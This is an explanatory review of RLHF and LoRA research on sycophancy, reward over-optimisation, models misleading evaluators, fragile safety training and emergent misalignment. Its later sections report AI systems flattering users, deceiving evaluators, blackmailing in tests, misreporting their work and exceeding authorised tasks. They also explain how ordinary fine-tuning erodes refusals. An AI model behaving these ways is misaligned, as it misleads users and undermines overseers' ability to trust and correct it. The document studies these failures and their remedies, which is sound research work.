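Updating weights along their main singular directions doesn't seem to be harmful in itself. LoRA-RLPO starts from those directions and had the highest average score, and TinyLoRA's updates lie entirely within them. These results complicate Zhu and colleagues' view that RLVR works by avoiding those directions.

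The evidence that the new initialisations beat plain LoRA is weak. The best one is ahead by 2.6 points, less than the standard deviation of plain LoRA's scores. Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The bound depends on A through the largest singular value of I − AᵀA. They choose an A with perpendicular rows of length 1 because it gives the minimum value, 1. But setting A to zero also gives 1, and if B starts at zero too, the adapter can never learn. Plain LoRA's random A normally gives 1 as well, because its rows are nearly perpendicular at rank 16. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the new methods to plain LoRA.

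### Can low rank replace the KL penalty?

Sun and colleagues found that removing the KL penalty from their LoRA runs did not lower the win rate, which was 48.2% without the penalty and 47.5% with it. They suggest that LoRA already limits how far the policy can move, because it leaves most of the weights unchanged.

Their own measurements count against this explanation. Late in training, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model was about six times as large without a penalty as with the standard one, so LoRA had not kept the policy close. In Zhang and colleagues' PiSSA runs, a more extreme case, the policy changed rapidly and collapsed even though the adapters had a rank of only 16.

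Sun and colleagues also lacked the hardware to run full fine-tuning without the KL penalty, so they couldn't show that their results without it depended on LoRA. DAPO trains every weight without a KL penalty and works, but its rewards come from a checker, which is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, win rates dropped considerably once the divergence passed about 0.12 per token, so a run without a penalty has to stop before then.

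Using the Jensen–Shannon divergence as the penalty instead gave the best win rate, 49.8%, which was higher than with no penalty. This divergence compares the policy and the reference model with the average of the two.

Sun and colleagues saw saving memory as one reason to drop the penalty, since training would no longer need the reference model. But with LoRA, the program can get the reference probabilities by switching the adapter off, so keeping the penalty requires an extra forward pass and almost no extra memory. When training against a learned reward model, the extra computation is worth it because the penalty gives some protection against drift.

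## Where does RLHF fail to produce the behaviour people want?

RLHF can fail because people misjudge answers, because the reward model misjudges what people want, or because the policy behaves badly in situations that training didn't cover. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) sorts the known problems in roughly this way. It calls a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could solve it, and fundamental if a full solution would need a different method. Careless labelling is tractable, while people's inability to judge very difficult work is fundamental.

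### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a false belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time when a user questioned its correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" These models are long out of date, but the study's search for a cause in the preference data is still useful.

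The researchers took 15,000 human comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. They then predicted the human choices with

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ_i w_i f_i))

where f_i is 1 if answer a has more of feature i, −1 if answer b does, and 0 if they are equal. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the score gap built from named features. It predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

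Reinforcement learning can amplify any small majority preference, including this one for agreeable answers. If people choose the more agreeable of two answers 56% of the time, and the reference model is equally likely to give either, the best policy with β = 0.1 gives the agreeable one 92% of the time.

The reward model for Claude 2 had a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues used it to score answers to users who had stated one of 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that came with an explanation usually scored above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

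More recent work suggests that preference data is only part of the cause of sycophancy, perhaps a small part. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and only some forms of sycophancy increased after that. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage in three families of open models. Pretraining and SFT accounted for much of it, and preference training often had little or no effect. In all three families, the four most sycophantic datasets were SFT datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human preferences and found that people favoured validating answers only slightly on average, often in cases where agreement was appropriate.

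These findings make it unlikely that training on human preferences always makes a model flatter users, but they may not apply to every kind of feedback. Open developers often take their preference pairs from other models, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3, while a commercial developer can train on the reactions of millions of users.

In the best-known failure, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

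Suppose, for illustration, that the main reward is 2.0 for an honest answer and 1.5 for a flattering one, while the user ratings are 0.2 and 0.9. If the user rating has a weight of 0.5, the honest answer has the higher total, 2.1 to 1.95. Raising that weight to 1 gives the flattering answer the higher total, 2.4 to 2.2.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't prevent this. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. A trial that measures whether users like a model will tend to miss sycophancy because, like the training signal, it relies on people's approval.

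OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before each release and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking one. Changing the reward model can also help. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversations given to Claude 2's reward model, which made it select less sycophantic answers, though it still did much worse than a judge that always prefers the truth. If *Don't Blame The Preferences* is right about where sycophancy comes from, developers also need to remove it from their SFT data.

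### Answers that mislead the evaluator

People can reward a wrong answer because it looks right. Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand that researchers trained with human feedback to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer instead, because this looked like grasping on a flat image.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models learn something similar. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with SFT and then PPO on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The reward came from a model of human judgements, either for this task or for general chat. In the other task, the model wrote programs and earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests. This imitated human evaluators, who mostly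 relied on a few simple tests of their own.

The researchers then asked people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The table shows how often the evaluators were wrong before and after reinforcement learning, and how often they accepted a wrong output as correct:

| Task and reward | Evaluators wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
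| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, although the models were barely more accurate. The question-answering models invented more convincing evidence and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programs that models wrote became harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

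Errors in the experiment probably caused much of this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code had cut off some of the text. The policy therefore couldn't learn to be right, which left persuasion as a way to earn reward. When they fixed these errors and repeated the experiment that used the general reward model, this time with a newer Llama model, RLHF appeared to improve accuracy greatly and the misleading behaviour disappeared. They didn't repeat the other two experiments, but found the code had also cut off about 35% of the programming prompts.

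The table is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It may still show what happens when a reward can't distinguish correct answers from persuasive ones. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

The most direct remedy is to reward correctness itself. When Wen and colleagues did this, their models became more accurate and misled people far less often. But rewarding correctness requires a reliable way to check answers, which tasks that need RLHF often lack.

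Giving evaluators more time may not be enough. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Another option is to give evaluators help from AI, which could criticise the answer, write tests for a program or argue the opposing side. These methods are promising, but Wen and colleagues note that most studies of them hadn't tested whether they help people catch subtle, misleading errors.

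AI feedback replaces the human judge with a model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that this has worked for fine-tuning language models. Fatigue and time pressure don't affect a model's judgments, but a persuasive wrong answer could mislead it, as it could a human.

### People who disagree

Labellers' preferences would differ even if they all judged carefully. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates as low as 63% in large RLHF projects. Standard RLHF treats this disagreement as noise around a single correct score.

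Suppose 60% of people strongly prefer short answers and 40% strongly prefer long ones. If the Bradley–Terry reward gap between short and long answers is 2 for the first group and −2 for the second, they choose the short answer 88% and 12% of the time, respectively. Together they choose it 0.6 × 88% + 0.4 × 12% ≈ 58% of the time, so the reward model learns a gap of about 0.3, which is a mild preference for short answers that nobody in the population has. With β = 0.1, the best policy then gives short answers about 95% of the time, so 40% of people nearly always get the kind they dislike.

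The reward model's only inputs are the prompt and the answer, so it must give an answer the same score whoever is asking. If two people rank a pair of answers in opposite orders, its scores will be wrong for at least one of them, however many labels it is trained on.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose 60% of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 1 and B at 10. A wins 60% of the comparisons, but B's average value is 4 and A's is only 1. Casper and colleagues use similar numbers to show that comparisons favour answers with a high median value rather than a high average.

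When labellers disagree, RLHF favours the majority view among them, which may differ from the majority view among users. About half of InstructGPT's labellers, for example, were 25 to 34 years old.

One remedy is to give the reward model information about the person and train the policy to adapt, which would require developers to record who made each choice. OpenAI acknowledged the underlying problem after the GPT-4o episode, writing in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. But a model that adapts to people's tastes can also start to agree with their mistakes, so personalisation may make sycophancy harder to control.

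### Over-optimising the reward model

A reward model imitates human judgements imperfectly, and training can exploit its errors. The scores it gives then keep rising while the answers get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

Measuring this with people would require a huge number of judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in their place:

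1. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the gold reward model.
2. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers.
3. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels.
4. They optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and used the gold model to measure the true quality of its answers.

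They optimised the policy both with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n changes no weights, but it does change the probability of each answer. If an answer scores higher than a fraction u of the policy's answers, best-of-n multiplies its probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers gives the KL divergence from the original policy:

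KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence is 0.64 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. It grows slowly because each further unit requires almost three times as many samples.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depends on the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL, as follows:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The gold score R starts at zero. The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. The first term describes the initial improvement, and the second describes the damage from over-optimisation.

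For best-of-n, the gold score R peaks at d = a/(2b). If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the gold score is back to zero, so the chosen answers are no better than the original policy's. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79, at a KL divergence of about 20.

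The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, which means less over-optimisation, and more training data also reduced over-optimisation. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Random errors in the reward model can't fully explain the fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average would then, on average, be 1 point above average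 in gold score, because half of its lead is noise. The gold score would rise more slowly than expected, but it would never fall.

These results leave out human error, since the gold model's labels are correct by definition, and they come from models of the GPT-3 generation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a similar design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It derived a new formula that also accounts for the amount of preference data and explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The study optimised by best-of-n and by directly reweighting the policy's answers, so it doesn't show how well the formula predicts a full reinforcement-learning run.

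DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO-type methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

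### Remedies for over-optimisation

The KL penalty is the standard protection, but it seems to work mainly by limiting how far training goes. Gao and colleagues found that policies at the same KL divergence had the same gold score with or without a penalty, so stopping early would have worked just as well. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The penalty is still useful in practice because a developer without a gold model doesn't know exactly when to stop.

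Collecting new human comparisons during training addresses the cause more directly, since the reward model can then learn about the new kinds of answers the policy produces. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula predicts

R = d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k)

In the example above, splitting the run into two rounds would raise the gold score from 1.79 to about 3.0. This prediction assumes that the constants stay the same in each round and that the distances add up. It can't hold for very large k, because the predicted score would rise without limit.

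Developers can also train several reward models and compare their scores. If only one gives an answer a very high score, the policy may be exploiting an error in that model. Casper and colleagues suggest using such disagreement to detect over-optimisation, but they give no test results. This method can't detect errors that all the models share. For example, reward models trained on the same comparisons might all score long answers too highly.

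### From chat to agentic tasks

A policy can behave badly even when the reward was right on every prompt in training. RLHF narrows a model's range of answers and can damage its calibration, as the formula for the best policy predicts. It can also produce good behaviour in conversation that doesn't carry over to agentic tasks, where the model uses tools to do things like send emails or run programs.

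*Teaching Claude why* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time in tests that gave it the opportunity. Anthropic considered whether its rewards had encouraged such behaviour, whether training on other skills had caused it, or whether safety training had left a gap, and concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Almost all of the alignment training for Claude 4 was RLHF on ordinary chat, without tool use. That was enough for chat, but in agentic tests the model fell back on tendencies from pretraining.

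Anthropic then changed its training. One new dataset involved users who could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking norms or avoiding oversight, a situation quite different from the blackmail tests. Anthropic reports that its changes reduced misbehaviour in tests it hadn't used for training, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the blackmail tests. This is evidence that training can close the gap, but the results come from Anthropic's own tests, and these models also differ from Opus 4 in other ways.

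In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), models with access to tools sometimes wrote a refusal but made the prohibited tool call anyway. A reward model that reads only the final message would miss the call. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tested agents on 2,787 groups of related tasks, and no agent was consistently good at both completing authorised work and blocking hidden harm.

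Safety training can persist in agentic settings. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites a study in which it survived later training for helpfulness, although the trade-off between safety and helpfulness differed from the one in chat.

Several proposed remedies train or correct agents on whole sequences of actions. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a method that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask for confirmation before sensitive actions. Another method, RUBAS, works like a rubric, with separate scores for the choice of tool, the details passed to it, the final response and helpfulness. An agent that refuses politely while deleting a file would score well on its response and badly on its tool use. Rubrics can make such failures visible, but the policy may still learn to exploit whatever the judge misses.

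An added module can also correct an agent without retraining it. In *AgentBoundary*, a module that adjusts the agent's reasoning increased the authorised work completed in all ten setups and maintained or improved the blocking of hidden harm in eight.

OpenAI's newest models still have this problem. In September 2026, the company shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

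These results don't establish that RLHF was the cause. The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, so rewards for persistence, from people or automatic checks, may have made it more willing to exceed its limits. This is only a guess, and OpenAI had yet to investigate what made the model worse, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

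## How durable is alignment training when a model is fine-tuned again?

Later fine-tuning can undo some of the behaviour that RLHF trained into a model. Customers and researchers commonly train a LoRA adapter for their own task on a chat model that has already been through preference training. LoRA freezes the aligned weights, but this doesn't preserve the behaviour, because the adapter changes what the model computes. The new loss measures only how well the model reproduces the new examples. It includes no reward model or KL penalty, so nothing in it penalises the model for losing what it learned before.

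### Accidental loss of safety behaviour

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that training on ordinary, harmless datasets can make a chat model less safe. People can also deliberately fine-tune a model to remove its safety training, and the defences described below don't reliably prevent this.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured the accidental loss of alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They fine-tuned two chat models on three harmless tasks, then gave them 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer. In the runs with warm-up, the learning rate rose gradually over the first ten steps.

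| Training data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-7B-Chat, with warm-up | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Summaries of chats | 23.4 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| School maths | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The damage to Llama happened almost immediately. In one run on the summaries, the rate reached 22.1% after ten steps and only 25.5% after more than 600. Warm-up prevented most of the damage, and the model learned the tasks just as well. Gemma lost very little even without warm-up, perhaps partly because its learning rate was a quarter of Llama's.

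Qi and colleagues suggest that the cause is a mismatch in how answers begin. Llama had learned to open its replies with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the training examples start directly with the answer. If the model gives an example's first token a probability of 0.01, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit is −0.99, compared with −0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9. The first few tokens therefore produce the largest gradients, and the first few training steps can disrupt how the model opens all its replies, including refusals. The effect of warm-up supports this hypothesis.

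It's hard to predict which harmless data will weaken a model's alignment. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a study in which lists, bullet points and mathematical formats tended to do the most damage. In Qi and colleagues' tests, however, maths problems did the least damage to Llama.

### How many tokens deep safety training goes

The first few tokens of an answer matter so much because alignment training seems to act mainly on them. Qi and colleagues collected a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests. They gave a base model and its chat version each request and the first k − 1 tokens of its answer, then calculated the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for token k. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones, consistent with Lin and colleagues' token-by-token comparison.

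A change this shallow can look very effective in tests. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so cutting the first token's probability from 0.5 to 0.0001 makes the whole answer 5,000 times less likely, even if nothing else changes. But if the answer does begin with that token, the rest is as likely as it was in the base model.

The base model, Llama-2-7B, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answer with a refusal phrase, that fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The model had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing usually don't go on to comply. Alignment training can therefore prevent many harmful answers just by making such openings likely. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the aligned version, began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases.

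Neither SFT nor reinforcement learning does much to train refusals beyond the first few tokens. People don't naturally write example answers that start out harmful and then become refusals. In reinforcement learning, a model that refuses from the first token almost never samples a harmful opening, so it has little chance to learn to recover from one. The exact solution to the RLHF objective wouldn't have this weakness if the reward model scored a late refusal higher than a complete harmful answer, because that solution shifts probability towards higher-reward continuations after every possible opening.

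As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the missing cases, using further SFT on 256 safety examples. Half the time, they started the response with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and trained the model to switch to a refusal from there. To preserve its other behaviour, they also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with its own original answers.

Afterwards, the model differed from the base model much more at later tokens. When the researchers began its answer with 5 to 40 harmful tokens, it gave a harmful answer 3% to 5% of the time, compared with 42% to 57% before. Its win rate in a general chat test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. It also withstood ordinary fine-tuning better. After training on the chat summaries without warm-up, it gave harmful answers to 2.1% of requests, compared with 23.4% for the original model.

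The depth of safety training depends on the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did.

Alignment is also shallower in the model's outputs than in its activations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted, partway through answers, the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn. The hidden states at those tokens separated harmful from harmless answers increasingly well as the answers got longer. The model apparently represents the harm in what it is writing, but this doesn't reliably stop it from continuing.

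### Do models return to their pretraining?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general reason why alignment is fragile. It argues that models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to pull them back towards the distribution they learned in pretraining.

Ji and colleagues treat a model as a compression program with limited capacity, shared between a large pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset. In their theory, fine-tuning on a third, even smaller dataset worsens the model's fit to the first two at rates inversely proportional to their sizes. If pretraining used 10 trillion tokens and alignment used 1 billion, the fit to the alignment data would deteriorate about 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. They compare the two datasets to springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring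 further.

"Language Models Resist Alignment" tested two predictions. The first was that moving a model back towards its starting point should be easier than moving it forward. The researchers saved three checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and trained each one on text generated by the others. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's text gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, on Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.2320 compared with 0.2327. The two directions also used different texts, so the loss may have been lower because the earlier checkpoints' text was easier to predict.

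The second prediction was that a more thoroughly trained model would revert faster. Models trained on more positive film reviews initially wrote more positive text, but their positivity scores dropped faster when the researchers then trained them on a few negative reviews. The decline later slowed. The researchers saw the same pattern with safety data, and it was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

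These results show that a small amount of training can reverse earlier fine-tuning. They don't show that pretraining pulls the model back, because training on negative reviews itself pushes the model away from positive text. A better test would train on neutral data and check whether the model moved closer to its base model than the data alone would explain. The theorem also treats the datasets as if the model had learned them all together, although alignment comes after pretraining. The main experiments used only SFT, so they don't show how elastic a model is after RLHF.

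Dataset size alone also doesn't easily explain Qi and colleagues' warm-up result. The same model learned the same data equally well, but lost far less of its safety behaviour when the first training steps were smaller. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several competing explanations for the loss, more than one of which may be right. Two of them are that safety depends on a small share of the weights and that the content of some harmless data overrides it.

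### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also create new bad behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and found that it sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including some that expressed a wish to take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected for showing interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so the misalignment depended on the flaws in the code, not just on fine-tuning.

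Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an affected model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help while giving harmful answers to innocent questions. A test with only harmful requests could miss the problem.

Later in 2025, Turner and colleagues produced the effect by fine-tuning Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They found that a single rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced the rank-1 result on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

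A small adapter can have broad effects because rank limits how many directions it can write, not how many prompts it affects. A rank-1 adapter acts like a steering vector b with a variable strength, a·x, where x is the layer's input. If a·x is 3 for a question about investments and 2 for a question about marriage, the adapter adds 3b to the layer's output for the first and 2b for the second. If b makes reckless advice more likely, both answers get worse. The effect would stay limited to investments only if a·x were close to zero on all other questions. Training on financial questions alone doesn't push a·x toward zero elsewhere, because the loss is computed only on those questions.

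### Is there a single direction for misalignment?

In another 2025 follow-up, Soligo and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from the activations of each of several affected models. The directions were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, which suggested that different kinds of bad data lead to the same internal change.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that whether different datasets misalign a model in the same direction depends on the format of the data. In an Olmo model, the directions from bad medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. Rewriting advice as code, with the same content, reduced the misalignment that training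 caused by about half on average across the models and datasets tested.

The same study found that the effect fades with distance from the training data. The researchers measured the distance between each test prompt's activations in the original model and the average activations for the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, more distant prompts received less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. In three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. This wasn't true in the fourth, insecure code, so open-endedness can't be the whole explanation.

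A single direction can therefore be enough to cause broad misalignment, even if not every misaligned model uses it. Distance also helps explain why the behaviour is broad but uneven. It would not be uneven if training had simply replaced the assistant with an evil character.

### How common is it?

Emergent misalignment is much less reliable than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein trained rank-32 adapters on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs, and three others did in one of the two. Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment.

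Two of the three inconsistent cases involved base models. These hadn't gone through full alignment training, so a return to pretraining can't easily explain why they got worse. But their training data may have included some instructions and answers, and each result appeared in only one run.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much its bad behaviour increased. The study measured eight kinds of bad behaviour and scored each increase as a share of the largest increase possible. For example, a behaviour that rose from 20% to 60% of answers would score 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The models' average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with good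 answers, and the behaviour of these models hardly changed.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation comes mostly from models with more than 200 billion parameters, while the largest model in the other study had 70 billion. Smaller models may be fairly resistant to insecure code but not to other data. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination only once. Ministral also lost general ability, which may account for part of its high score. Qwen3.8-27B's resistance may come from its unusual architecture, since the adapters changed the attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers.

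### Slower training and early stopping

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the last checkpoint that wasn't significantly more misaligned than the secure-code model had already learned 93% of the task on average. On GPT-4o, where they couldn't inspect checkpoints, they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

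Early stopping didn't work as well for bad medical advice. All 12 models tested became misaligned, and none could learn 90% of the task first. Finding no significant difference also doesn't prove that a checkpoint is safe. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that early stopping removed the misalignment in one of Schreiber and Goldstein's models but only suppressed its expression in another. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried different learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) and found none that clearly improved alignment at a similar training loss, so part of the benefit of stopping early may come from learning less.

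For harmless data, the case for gentle training is stronger, because warm-up protected Llama without reducing its task performance.

### Constraining the first tokens

Qi and colleagues also designed a loss that limits changes to the start of an answer. It multiplies each token's usual gradient by

w = 2 / (1 + exp(β · gain))

where the gain is how far the token's log-probability has risen above its value in the original chat model. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. At a gain of 1, w is 0.24 when β is 2, but 0.95 when β is 0.1, so learning slows sharply near the start of the answer and continues almost normally after that.

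On harmless data, the constraint added little to warm-up. After training on summaries, Llama gave harmful answers to 3.2% of requests with both methods, compared with 3.8% with warm-up alone. After training on school maths, its accuracy on that task was 37.4% with both, compared with 41.6% with warm-up alone. The constraint without warm-up left the rate of harmful answers at 23.1% after training on summaries. The gain is zero at the start of training, so w is 1 and the constraint doesn't shrink the first steps.

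### Mixing in safety data

Adding safety examples to the customer's data puts refusal back into the training objective, so the model is penalized if it stops refusing. These examples need to resemble the rest of the data in superficial ways, or the results can mislead. Rao and colleagues trained a misaligned model on sound financial advice, and 40 examples seemed to correct the misalignment and even make the model resistant to further bad advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the resistance disappeared.

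A mitigation can also hide some misalignment rather than remove it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study of three mitigations used in production, which reduced misalignment but left some that appeared only in particular contexts, including harmless ones.

### Projecting the adapter

LoRA makes another defence possible, because a developer can edit the adapter separately from the model. If a direction s of length 1 in a layer's input signals a harmful request, the developer can remove it from each row a of the matrix A:

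a_new = a − (a·s)s

For a = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and s = (1, 0, 0), the new row is (0, 0, 0.8), so the adapter no longer responds to s, but adapters in earlier layers can still change how much of s reaches this one. Yang and colleagues found that DPO works through small shifts in many neurons, which suggests that protecting a few directions may not cover everything safety training changed. Domingues and colleagues list safety constraints designed for LoRA among the methods that reduce emergent misalignment but don't eliminate it.

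### Screening data and testing the result

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can screen customers' data before training to catch openly harmful examples. But chat summaries and database queries would pass any reasonable filter, and training on them still weakened Llama's refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) also cites evidence of gaps in data screening and in defences that cover only the first tokens.

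Testing the fine-tuned model is more direct, if the tests are broad enough. In Domingues and colleagues' study, models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but their score for discrimination rose by 0.18. A useful test set would include harmful requests, to check whether the model still refuses them, and innocent open-ended questions, to detect emergent misalignment. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards. This finding and Li and colleagues' results on distance suggest that any misalignment is most likely to show on prompts that resemble the customer's own data, so the test set should also include some of those.
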